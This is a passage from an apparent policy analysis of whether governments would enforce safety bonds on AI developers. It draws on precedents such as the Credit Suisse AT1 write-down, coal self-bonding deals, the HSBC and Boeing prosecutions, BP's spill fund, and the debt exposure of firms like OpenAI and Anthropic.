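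The Dodd-Frank living-will rules and the TLAC standard did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank, whose parent company was too small, or to Signature Bank, which had no parent company. Their failures therefore show less about bail-in than about the deposit insurance limit, a loss rule that officials had announced for decades and then waived over a weekend. Officials imposed losses on the banks' owners, which was unlikely to start another run, and spared the depositors. That suggests a government would find it easier to take a safety bond from an AI developer's owners than to impose a penalty that falls on hospitals and companies using the developer's models.

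### Why Credit Suisse's bondholders lost everything

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, was much larger and had issued plenty of bail-in debt. Customers had been leaving for months, and by mid-March 2023 it was running out of cash. On March 19, the Swiss government announced that UBS would buy it. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*, the state backed the deal with a 9 billion franc guarantee against losses and a liquidity facility of up to 100 billion francs. Credit Suisse had drawn 168 billion francs in liquidity aid by the end of the month and repaid it all, according to cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader*.

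The same evening FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. Shareholders received $3.23 billion, according to WealthBriefingAsia's *FINMA Itemises Credit Suisse's Bond Write-Down* (2023). The law firm William Fry points out that this reversed the usual order, in which shareholders lose everything before any bondholder does.

FINMA's first ground for the write-down was contractual. It said the bonds' terms provided for a complete write-down after a "viability event", in particular if the bank received extraordinary government support, and it considered the government-guaranteed loans to be such support. This trigger did not require shareholders to take losses first. The second ground was an emergency ordinance, to which the government added a clause that day authorizing FINMA to order the write-down.

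The shareholders kept some value because Switzerland arranged a merger instead of a formal resolution, in which the normal order of losses would have applied. Press reports put UBS's first offer at about $1 billion, so the bank's board and main shareholders evidently had some bargaining power, which the AT1 holders lacked. The government had used the emergency law to remove the shareholders' right to vote on the deal, but it still wanted a quick agreement.

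Swiss officials also had a plan to bail in tens of billions of francs of other debt, but chose not to use it because they feared a wider financial crisis. Hellwig had predicted this reluctance. But under the rules on AT1 bonds, a regulator took 16.5 billion francs within hours from investors that included PIMCO, BlackRock and Invesco, some of the world's largest asset managers, while the state was rescuing the bank. Skeptics of bail-in might have doubted that this would happen. It shows that a government can rescue a company without sparing all its investors from losses.

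The write-down was also in the rescuers' interest. Canceling the bonds cut Credit Suisse's debt by 16.5 billion francs, which strengthened the bank UBS was buying and cost the state nothing that weekend.

### What the courts did afterwards

About 3,000 bondholders brought some 360 cases against the order. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), FINMA argued that the order was a political act of state security that no court could review, and the Swiss Federal Administrative Court rejected that argument. On October 1, 2025, the court annulled the order in the lead case.

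According to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025), the contractual trigger for the write-down had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state had given it liquidity (ready cash) rather than capital. An analysis by CDBF explains that the contract required either that the write-down be necessary to prevent insolvency or that the bank had received public support that improved its capital, and the court found neither.

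The court also found that the order lacked an adequate legal basis, because taking investors' property required a clear statute and the existing banking law was too vague. The court held that the clause added to the ordinance on March 19 was unconstitutional. But it did not decide whether to reverse the write-down, so the bondholders have received nothing.

FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the effect of the ruling. The bonds therefore remain worthless for now, as Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* explains, and the other cases are on hold until the court decides. The appeal was still pending on October 22, 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026), and no later decision is known. It's unclear who would pay if the bondholders win. *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025) reports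 that UBS could face billions in liabilities, or none.

Other rulings have favored the state. The Federal Supreme Court dismissed a former shareholder's claim for damages and, in written reasons published in September 2026, accepted that the conditions for emergency law existed, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026). A US appeals court held in July 2026 that Switzerland was immune from a suit for about $370 million because it had acted as a regulator, not a market participant, as Bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland* reports. Neither ruling settles whether FINMA could cancel the bonds. A group of Japanese holders has also taken Switzerland to arbitration under a trade agreement, according to *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* by Khosa (2026), whose law firm represents investors.

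The most useful comparison is with the bankers' bonuses. The government canceled unpaid bonuses for Credit Suisse's top executives and cut them by 50% and 25% for the next two levels. The Administrative Court ruled against this too, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in September 2026. It relied on an article of the Banking Act, written long before the crisis, that required the government to restrict bonuses at a bank receiving state aid. The employees had also been warned in their pay plans. The court refused to treat the cuts as only a delay until UBS had repaid the aid, because paying the bonuses later would create "perverse incentives".

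When the Indian government rebuilt the failing Yes Bank in March 2020, its draft plan would have canceled AT1 bonds worth 84 billion rupees, then about $1.1 billion. The final plan left that clause out, but the bank's administrator canceled the bonds anyway a day later. In October 2026, India's Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so (Mansukhlal Hiralal & Company, *Supreme Court Holds Yes Bank Administrator Lacked Authority*, 2026). The administrator had relied on a general clause preserving existing powers, and the court refused to infer such a specific power from it (Legal 500, *Supreme Court Decides The Limits On The Power To Write Down*, 2026).

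Switzerland has since changed its rules. Provisions the government published on October 1, 2025, define FINMA's powers in a viability event and rank AT1 holders ahead of shareholders, according to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025).

The chance of a reversal can weaken a safety bond in the same way as an offset. Suppose a developer forfeits $4 billion and sees an even chance that a court will return it four years later without interest. At a 10% discount rate, the possible refund is worth about 34% of the bond. If the chance of establishing a breach is 50%, the expected loss from breaking the commitment falls from $2 billion to about $1.3 billion. This matters only if the developer can see the legal weakness before it decides whether to run the test, so an unforeseeable mistake by the regulator has no effect on that decision.

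### Failure as a trigger, conduct as a trigger

AT1 bonds lose value because a bank is in trouble, whatever the cause, whereas a developer loses a safety bond because it broke a commitment, even if it is thriving. This changes what a government gains by enforcing the loss. Canceling Credit Suisse's bonds left the bank 16.5 billion francs better off, while collecting a $4 billion safety bond leaves the developer $4 billion poorer. The speed of the Swiss write-down is therefore weak evidence that a government would take a bond from a developer close to collapse.

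The bank cases are even weaker evidence about a healthy developer, because healthy banks do not normally write down their AT1 bonds. The nearest parallels are the Wells Fargo sanction and ordinary fines on banks.

The people who lose are also different. AT1 holders did not run Credit Suisse, and beforehand they could only demand more interest or refuse to lend. If a developer funded its safety bond by selling similar securities, outside investors would bear the forfeiture and the owners might keep their shares. The bonus cuts affected people closer to the decisions, but the cuts were small. According to cash.ch, the affected employees lost an average of 68,000 francs and kept an average of 1.4 million in cash pay from their last year.

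It would be harder to prove over a weekend that a developer's conduct had triggered a bond. FINMA needed only to point to a government loan that everyone knew about, yet the meaning of that trigger is still in dispute more than three years later. The parties could argue far more over whether a developer ran an adequate safety test. But if a breach has not caused a disaster, a court has time to hear the case before any money moves, a chance bondholders did not get in March 2023.

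The bank cases do apply to how a bond should be written. The bonus cuts survived in Switzerland because a statute and the pay contracts had provided for them years earlier. Popular's investors lost under a European law already in force. The contested Swiss write-down rested partly on a clause added the same day. In India the administrator relied on a general clause, after the government had deleted the one that would have canceled the bonds. A regulator that wants to keep a forfeited bond should make sure that, before the developer posts it, the law specifies the regulator's power to take it, the exact breach that triggers forfeiture and the order in which people lose money.

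## Bonds and penalties softened for firms outside banking

Banks are an unusual test because one failing bank can bring down others within days. Coal companies, aircraft makers and oil companies usually fail more slowly, and governments have held bonds from some of them and fined others. Coal mining bonds are the closest to a safety bond, because federal law sets in advance what a mining company must do and how much money must back its promise. Yet when three of the largest American coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, state regulators accepted, for the duration of the bankruptcies, security worth about 15% of what the companies had promised.

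### A bond with nothing behind it

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires a coal company to restore the land it mines and to post a bond large enough for the regulator to do the work if the company doesn't. States run most of the program, and the federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE) oversees them. A surety can guarantee the bond, or the company can deposit collateral such as cash or property. States may also accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay, with nothing set aside. According to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), these guarantees totaled about $10.2 billion in 2017, including $1.2 billion in self-bonds.

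The Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality's *Reclamation Process Report* (2019) traces the state's self-bonding to 1982, when sureties couldn't cover the large surface mines opening in the West. Insurers' reluctance to cover AI risks could push a regulator of AI developers to allow self-bonding too.

Regulators accepted self-bonds from coal companies that passed financial tests, instead of requiring collateral. A company needed a record of solvency and one of three things: an A credit rating, $20 million of fixed assets in the United States, or a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States, but a state often didn't know what the company had promised elsewhere. Before the bankruptcies, Wyoming alone held $2.07 billion in coal self-bonds.

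### Alpha, Arch and Peabody

In April 2015 Wyoming warned Alpha Natural Resources that it no longer passed the tests for self-bonding. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that at the end of May the state told the company to find other cover for roughly $400 million. A spokesman for the regulator called the rules "very clear." A company that can't replace its self-bond must stop mining and start restoring the land. Alpha sued. According to WyoFile, a state judge postponed the case for settlement talks, and four days later Alpha filed for bankruptcy without having posted any of the replacement cover.

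Wyoming reached a settlement in September that put the state first in line for $61 million of a $411 million bond if Alpha went out of business. The other $350 million ranked lower, according to Wyoming Public Media's *WY & Alpha Reach Agreement On Clean-Up Debt* (2015). In return, the state agreed not to revoke Alpha's permits or demand more security, according to Coal Age's *Alpha Works With Wyoming Regulators on Self-Bonding Deal*. Governor Matt Mead said in a statement that the deal gave Alpha "an opportunity to stay in business" (Vote Smart, *Governor Mead Announces Agreement Protecting Wyoming in Alpha Bankruptcy*).

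Arch Coal and Peabody Energy filed for bankruptcy in 2016 and reached similar deals.

| Company | Self-bonds covered by the deal | Security accepted during bankruptcy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (Wyoming) | $411 million | $61 million | 15% |
| Arch (Wyoming) | $486 million | about $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody (Wyoming, New Mexico, Indiana) | $1.14 billion | $176 million | 15% |

The shares are probably not identical by chance. Insurance Journal (2016) noted that Peabody's agreements resembled the earlier ones, and Alpha's settlement seems to have set the terms for the others, much as Buchanan's teacher invited more complaints by raising one student's grade. Lenders may also have influenced the shares. The loans that financed Peabody through its bankruptcy secured its 15%, according to Carrier Management (2016), and lenders may have been willing to give every state about the same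 terms.

Peabody's case shows that regulators can follow every rule and still end up with a bond that provides no security. Peabody began filing to renew its self-bonds 13 days before it went bankrupt. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of Coal Self-Bonding in Wyoming* (2018) found no false statements. Wyoming had followed its procedures when it approved about $700 million of self-bonds based on the audited year-end accounts of the healthy subsidiary that guaranteed them. State law did not let officials consider newer interim accounts.

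### Leniency or realism

It's hard to say whether the states were lenient or realistic. GAO reports that Wyoming thought Alpha was more likely to restore the land if it kept mining, and that demanding a new bond can weaken a company so much that it never restores the land. A government lawyer made a similar argument in court, calling Alpha's plan "a better outcome for reclamation and water treatment" than liquidation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alpha Natural Resources Reaches Deal with U.S. to Exit Bankruptcy, Clean-Up Mines* (2016).

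The environmental group Sierra Club (2016) also struck a deal with Alpha, though it had no stake in the mines' survival. An earlier settlement over water pollution would have cost the company up to $150 million, which Alpha indicated it couldn't pay. This suggests that Alpha's lack of money mattered more than political favor. A self-bond makes it hard to tell the two apart, because enforcing the bond threatens the company.

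Alpha, Arch and Peabody eventually replaced their self-bonds. Alpha took about 17 months from Wyoming's order to do so. Arch first argued that other guarantees would drain its cash, according to Insurance Journal's *Arch Coal Agrees to Fund Mine Cleanups to Exit Bankruptcy* (2016). Its final plan replaced all $485.5 million, Earthjustice's *Environmental Groups Applaud Decision to Replace Self-Bonding with Stronger Protections* reported. Peabody also moved to surety bonds. According to Courthouse News, when GAO criticized self-bonding, the National Mining Association replied that GAO had not cited a single self-bonded company that defaulted on its cleanup.

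The association's point is fair, but the public still carried a risk that nobody paid for. If a surety would have charged Alpha 3% a year to guarantee the $350 million that ranked lower, the free cover was worth about $15 million to the company over 17 months. The state would have lost far more if Alpha had collapsed.

Two governments got better terms by opposing transfers that Alpha needed. The US Interior Department threatened to block the transfer of Alpha's federal mining leases unless the company replaced its Wyoming self-bonds, according to the Casper Star Tribune's *Contura Acquires Wyoming Assets After Alpha's Bankruptcy Emergence*. West Virginia objected to the sale of Alpha's best assets and obtained $100 million in additional bonds, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *DEP Reaches Agreement in Principle with Alpha Natural Resources*. An AI developer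 in bankruptcy might similarly need a license or a data center permit, but an agency would have leverage only if it were willing to refuse approval.

Small operators did forfeit bonds. Between July 2007 and June 2016, coal companies forfeited more than 450 guarantees, mostly in Kentucky, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, where officials cited the many small mines. These figures show that collecting coal bonds was routine, but they don't prove that regulators favored large companies, since small ones may have abandoned their mines more often.

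The public also lost money after the Labor Department let some coal companies insure themselves for the benefits they owe to miners disabled by black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. A federal trust fund pays the benefits if these companies go bankrupt. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2020) summarize a GAO finding that the bankruptcies of Alpha, James River Coal and Patriot Coal moved $865 million of these debts to the fund. The companies' collateral covered 3% of what they owed.

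### Coal rules after the bankruptcies

In August 2016, OSMRE (2016) urged states to accept no new self-bonds until the coal market stabilized, which it did not expect before 2021. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016) quoted the agency's director as saying of self-bonds that "there is no money behind that promise." The next administration withdrew the advice in 2017 and reconsidered plans for stricter rules. In 2018 GAO asked Congress to abolish self-bonding, and by February 2026 it reported that Congress had not acted.

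Wyoming tightened its self-bonding rules more than the federal government did. Since 2019 it has accepted self-bonds only from the ultimate parent company, which closes the gap that Peabody's subsidiary had exposed. It assesses companies by credit ratings instead of accounting ratios and caps self-bonds at 50% to 75% of the total bond, depending on the rating. By 2017, coal companies' switch to surety bonds had already cut their self-bonds in Wyoming to $426 million.

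Federal oversight has weakened since. A rule that took effect in March 2026 makes it harder for OSMRE to challenge a state's program as a whole, according to National Law Review's *OSM Finalizes Oversight Rules to Closely Resemble 2020 Version* (2026). GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation*, released in November 2026, found that OSMRE's staff had fallen from 408 to 265 since 2024. The Labor Department also proposed looser rules for black-lung self-insurance, which Carter (2026) opposes on behalf of a legal aid group in *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance*. If Congress wrote a strict bond rule for AI after a disaster, that rule could be weakened in the same way ten years later.

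### Arthur Andersen and HSBC

Criminal penalties raise a different problem, because a convicted company can lose its license or its customers even if the fine is small. In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, for destroying documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in a fraud. Clients left before the trial began. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, stopped auditing public companies that August. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

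Andersen's collapse became the standard argument against prosecuting large companies. Prosecutors used deferred prosecution agreements more often, in which they file a charge and drop it later if the company pays, reforms and keeps out of trouble. In 2005 they used one with KPMG, another giant accounting firm, which paid $456 million over illegal tax shelters. Andersen's collapse had left only four such firms, which made each of them harder to punish, because destroying another would have left many large companies short of auditors.

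The fear that a conviction will destroy a company may be exaggerated. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff studied public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of the conviction. An accounting firm depends almost entirely on its reputation and needs a license to operate. A frontier AI developer also depends on trust, but it owns computers and software that customers could go on using.

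In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that weak controls had let drug cartels launder at least $881 million through its American branch, and that it had moved money for customers under US sanctions. It forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties, under an agreement that let the Justice Department drop the charges after five years. The official who announced the agreement said a criminal conviction would probably have stripped HSBC of its American banking license and endangered the financial system. A 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee said the department's money-laundering prosecutors had recommended prosecuting the bank, but their superiors refused.

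Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee in March 2013 that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them" when a charge might damage the economy. Two months later he told the House that people had misunderstood him and that no bank was too big to prosecute.

However, the government never offered to waive HSBC's financial penalty. It collected about $1.9 billion, roughly 9% of the bank's pre-tax profit that year, and gave up only the conviction. In 2014 the Justice Department obtained both guilty pleas and payments from Credit Suisse, which agreed to pay $2.6 billion, and BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, which agreed to pay almost $9 billion. Regulators let both banks keep their licenses. A safety bond takes money without affecting a company's licenses, so the HSBC case is weaker evidence that officials would waive a bond than the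 phrase "too big to jail" suggests.

### Boeing breaks its agreement

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to deceive aviation regulators about the flight-control software involved, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance program and met other conditions. The threat of prosecution thus worked somewhat like a bond on a safety-related commitment, which the Justice Department later said Boeing had broken.

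The announced total was more than $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million of it was a criminal penalty. Another $500 million went to the families of the dead. The remaining $1.77 billion compensated airlines, and Boeing had already set it aside in its accounts.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement expired, a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disputed this but agreed in July to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor for three years. In December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea, partly because he objected to the role of diversity policy in choosing the monitor.

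Instead of going to trial, the Justice Department agreed in May 2025 to drop the case for about $1.1 billion. Boeing would pay $243.6 million on top of its earlier penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programs. Boeing would not plead guilty, and it would hire a consultant in place of the independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that he disagreed with the department's view of the public interest but lacked the authority to refuse.

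Boeing would pay out about $688 million of that, or roughly 1% of its 2024 revenue. The new criminal penalty was the same as in the rejected plea, and the families received more than they would have under the plea. Boeing avoided the conviction and the outside monitor, and dropping the monitor may be the larger concession when the aim is to enforce a safety commitment.

There is little public evidence that Boeing's defense work led to this result. When the Justice Department announced the 2025 agreement, it argued that the deal would give the families compensation and finality. Defense work came up mainly in coverage of the rejected plea, because a felony conviction could have led to a ban on new federal contracts, though Boeing could have asked the Pentagon for an exception. In March 2025, with the charge still pending, the Air Force picked Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47. Nothing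 public shows that Boeing's legal trouble helped it win the contract, but the award probably made it hard for anyone at Boeing to believe that the government would soon stop buying from the company.

### Lockheed's loan guarantee

Lockheed, then one of the largest American military contractors, received help openly. By 1971 it had lost heavily on the C-5A military transport plane. Then Rolls-Royce, which was making the engines for Lockheed's new TriStar passenger jet, went bankrupt. The British government took over Rolls-Royce but wouldn't pay to finish the engine without assurance that Lockheed would survive.

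The Defense Department had already relaxed Lockheed's C-5A contract under Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law that lets the government amend a contract without getting anything in return if doing so would help national defense. Lockheed accepted a fixed loss of $200 million and the government paid the remaining costs, which amounted to a partial waiver. Officials might use the same power to relax an AI developer's safety commitment if it is part of a defense contract.

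The loan guarantee needed approval from Congress. Treasury Secretary John Connally defended it largely as a way to save jobs. Opponents, led by Senator William Proxmire, argued that it would reward bad management and invite other large companies to ask for the same. The House passed the bill by 192 votes to 189 and the Senate by 49 to 48. It let the government guarantee up to $250 million of new bank loans to a company whose failure would seriously hurt the economy or employment nationally or in a region. A company could qualify without its failure threatening national security, although Lockheed's military work was part of the reason its survival mattered.

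Lockheed borrowed up to $245 million under the guarantee and repaid it all by 1977. The government lost nothing, collected about $30 million in fees, and had first claim on the collateral, ahead of the banks that had already lent Lockheed $400 million. Taxpayers still bore the risk for six years, though, and the fees may have been too low to compensate them. Shareholders kept their shares, and the senior managers stayed until a bribery scandal forced them out in 1976. Other companies could see that the rescue had spared Lockheed's owners and managers, but also that the guarantee had passed the Senate by a single vote.

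### BP's $20 billion

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. In June, under pressure from President Obama, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for people and businesses the spill had harmed. American law capped an oil company's liability for economic damages at $75 million in most cases, but BP waived the cap. It paid $5 billion in 2010 and agreed to pay $1.25 billion a quarter after that, with oil assets pledged as security until the trust was fully funded. It also suspended its dividend for three quarters, so its shareholders lost income immediately.

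An independent administrator handled the claims, so BP did not decide individual payments and the government had little part in deciding them. In 2012 BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes and agreed to pay $4 billion. In 2015 it settled the main government claims for about $20.8 billion. BP was never close to avoiding liability, but being able to pay over many years made the settlement easier to bear.

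Two weeks after BP agreed to plead guilty, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended it from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity." BP was one of the military's largest fuel suppliers. It kept its existing contracts, sued over the suspension, and won the support of the British government. In March 2014 the agency lifted the ban in return for five years of outside monitoring, and within days BP was bidding for new drilling leases in the Gulf.

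Even BP had benefited earlier from being hard to replace. Before the spill, the same agency had considered banning the company over accidents and leaks in Texas and Alaska. A former official who worked on that case told ProPublica in 2010 that the Defense Department's dependence on BP fuel had discouraged a ban. This is one person's account, but it fits with the agency acting only after a disaster that the whole country had watched.

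Volkswagen and Airbus, two other important companies, also paid large penalties that they could afford. The German carmaker pleaded guilty in 2017 over software that cheated emissions tests, and paid $4.3 billion in penalties on top of its settlements with American customers. In 2020 Airbus, which supplies several European air forces, agreed to pay about $3.9 billion to France, Britain and the United States over bribery and, like HSBC, avoided a conviction.

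### How often large contractors lose their contracts

Officials can suspend a misbehaving company from federal contracting temporarily or debar it, usually for up to three years. Under the rules, these exclusions are meant to protect the government, not to punish, so a company that has fired those responsible can argue that the government no longer needs protection. An agency head can also buy from an excluded company for a "compelling reason."

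A committee of federal agencies counted 1,929 debarments in fiscal 2014, and there have been fewer in most years since. These totals include individuals and many small companies. They don't show how many large contractors avoided debarment, because there is no record of the cases in which an official decided not to act. The best-known attempt to fill this gap is a 2002 review of 43 of the largest federal contractors by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Four of the top ten had at least two criminal convictions, but only one of the 43 had been suspended or debarred, for five days. The group campaigns for stricter treatment, and its count is old and doesn't show how many of the contractors still deserved exclusion after they had reformed.

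Large contractors have sometimes faced more than a token ban. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new rocket-launch contracts because Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents during a competition between them. The Air Force moved about $1 billion of launches to Lockheed Martin. The suspension lasted 20 months, though officials made exceptions for launches they needed. In 2006 the two companies merged their launch businesses, and for years afterwards the Air Force had no other American company to launch its heaviest satellites, so it could not easily have repeated the punishment.

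### Why some companies paid in full

These cases are too few and too prominent to support a statistical rule, and several explanations usually fit each outcome. Comparing similar cases helps to distinguish between those explanations.

Solvency seems to matter most when the penalty is money. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, caused a 2018 wildfire that killed 85 people. Like BP, it faced public anger and had many victims, but it was in bankruptcy and millions of people depended on it for power. In May 2020 the state regulator announced a record penalty of more than $2.1 billion, then permanently suspended a $200 million fine, the only part payable to the state in cash. BP, which had earned more than $16 billion the year before its spill, paid in full.

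Prosecutors can be lenient toward a company even when a fine would not bankrupt it. HSBC could have survived almost any fine, but prosecutors would not risk convicting it because a conviction threatened its license, and customers could not have moved such a large bank's business elsewhere overnight. The availability of a substitute probably explains why Boeing lost launches in 2003, when Lockheed Martin could take them over. It explains less about Boeing's 2025 agreement with the Justice Department, which could have sought a conviction and left the Pentagon to decide whether to keep buying from the company.

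Visible victims make it harder for officials to do nothing, but their effect depends on who receives the money. The Gulf's fishermen and hotel owners wanted BP to pay because the trust would pay them. PG&E's fine would have gone to the state, while its fire victims were waiting for their own settlement from the same bankrupt company. Some families of Boeing's victims wanted a trial, which a payment couldn't give them.

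The outcome also depends on who holds the money before the breach, and coal gives a fairly clean comparison. Wyoming had three more coal bankruptcies in 2018 and 2019, at Westmoreland, Cloud Peak and Blackjewel. Sureties provided these companies' guarantees, and Blackjewel also put up some land as collateral. The Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality recorded no deal that cut the security to a fraction of the bond, although it had yet to settle what would replace Cloud Peak's bond after a sale. Unlike in the Alpha case, its officials didn't have to choose between keeping the guarantee and keeping the mines open. A surety can still demand repayment from the company, but an agency that already has a valid guarantee can let the company keep operating without giving up its claim.

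## Whether an AI developer is as hard to let fail as a large bank

Officials went easy on Alpha's cleanup bonds and HSBC's prosecution because they feared what would happen if the company closed or lost its license. They would have reason to fear the same for an AI developer if any of four claims about it were true:

- Its failure would spread losses through its lenders, its suppliers and the stock market.
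- Its customers, including the military, could not switch to another provider in time.
- A rival state, in practice China, would gain ground.
- Its models, staff and data centers would be lost along with the company.

A company can be vital in one of these ways and not in the others. Other investment banks could serve Lehman's clients, but its failure still spread losses around the world. A government would also have to save different things in each case. Lenders avoid a loss only if somebody pays them, whereas a hospital that relies on an AI model needs the model to keep running, whoever owns it.

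The public argument about AI developers began in November 2025, after OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested a government "backstop" for the industry's borrowing. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X that there would be no federal bailout. He reasoned that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that "If one fails, others will take its place," according to Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says ‘no federal bailout for AI’* (2025).

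### Who would lose money

A bank's failure spreads quickly because the bank borrows heavily and many of its lenders can withdraw their money at once. In 2008 investment banks held assets worth 30 to 40 times their own capital, according to Mind Matters, so a fall of about 3% in asset values could wipe out that capital. Mind Matters argued in November 2025 that most big technology companies had little debt and would survive if OpenAI never paid them what it owed.

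Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who helped design the US response to the 2008 crisis, made a similar point when he told Bloomberg that AI developers are "not banks". *OpenAI's Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble* (Harikrishnan, 2025) summarizes the interview. Furman thought the housing crash was so damaging because banks, insurers and money market funds all held mortgage securities that they believed were safe. He compared AI to the dot-com boom, whose collapse caused only a shallow recession. If a large developer failed, he expected less data center construction and possibly a mild recession. Furman advises OpenAI part-time on labor issues, but telling investors that nobody would rescue the company is unlikely to help it borrow.

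Companies have borrowed much more for AI since then. In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist also thought that a fall in AI shares need not spread through the financial system, because equity was funding most of the boom, according to Realtid's *IMF*. A year later the IMF was more worried. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe 14 deals since 2023 involving about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Typically, a chipmaker or cloud company invests in an AI business, which promises to buy the investor's chips or computing time. About $320 billion of the debt is tied to the businesses receiving the investment, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*. If one of them fails, its investor may lose its shares,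 the money it lent or guaranteed, and the sales it expected.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both large enough to cause losses like these. Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Other counts are lower because some contracts are conditional. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts the unconditional commitments Anthropic has made since late 2025 at $417 billion or more. In July 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $856 billion on computing, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. By December the figure was about $750 billion through the end of the decade, and OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by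 a partisan site in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026).

A $63 billion deal from October 2026 shows where losses might fall if Anthropic failed. A company set up for the deal will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026). Senior lenders provide about $45 billion. Junior lenders, who are repaid only after the senior lenders, provide about $18 billion, half of it from Blackstone's funds at a yield above 10%. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes, Broadcom pays the difference.

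If Anthropic owed $100 and the equipment sold for $60, Broadcom would pay $12.50. If the loans were still in their original proportions, the senior lenders would recover about everything and the junior lenders would lose almost everything. Broadcom estimates that it could owe as much as $43 billion, which is a lot of money, but it is a profitable chipmaker. The rest of the loss would fall on investors who accepted the risk for a high yield. Neither Broadcom nor these investors resemble a bank that can lose only 3% of its assets before it becomes insolvent.

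The loss could still reach the public. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reports that nearly every major mutual fund company, insurer and private equity firm has been buying AI debt. Some investors have also borrowed to buy AI shares, and they can be forced to sell within days. The IMF gave the example of the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which lost money on such bets in July 2026 and had to sell when its lenders demanded more collateral. The IMF still described financial markets as resilient three months later.

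Lenders evidently don't expect a rescue for every important company in the AI industry. CoreWeave rents data centers, fills them with chips and sells the computing power to customers that include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Horowitz reports in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that insurance against CoreWeave's default cost 1,314 basis points in late November 2026, or $13.14 a year per $100 of debt. Investors would have little reason to pay that much if the government were likely to repay the debt. The price is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because CoreWeave has no frontier model that officials might want to protect.

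### One company's failure or the end of the boom

In *After the AI Crash*, the Vanderbilt policy researcher Asad Ramzanali (2026) describes two ways an AI crash could unfold. Both begin when investors stop expecting enough profit from AI spending. In the milder case, the large cloud companies find it harder to borrow, stop building data centers and lay off workers. Companies that depend on their spending go bankrupt, and share prices fall. The dot-com crash followed this pattern, and 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs.

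In the worse case, the losses spread to the whole economy. Seven technology companies make up 35% of the value of the US stock market, and pensions, life insurance and retirement accounts fund some of the private loans to the industry. As shares and loans lose value, banks lend less to unrelated businesses. Some funds and insurers may become insolvent, and households cut their spending, which causes more businesses to fail. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a fall like the dot-com crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth.

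A $20 trillion loss would be larger than the $17 trillion that households lost in the 2008 crisis, but it would be about 11% of the roughly $175 trillion that American households had in 2025, compared with 26% of their wealth in the crisis. Furman also argued that technology shares make up a smaller part of household wealth than housing did, so a fall in their value would reduce spending less.

Ramzanali gives good reasons to fear the end of the AI boom, but they don't apply equally to the failure of one developer. The crash he describes starts when investors lose faith in the whole industry, and saving OpenAI would not restore that faith. If OpenAI failed because it had managed its money badly or forfeited a safety bond, investors might move their money to its rivals.

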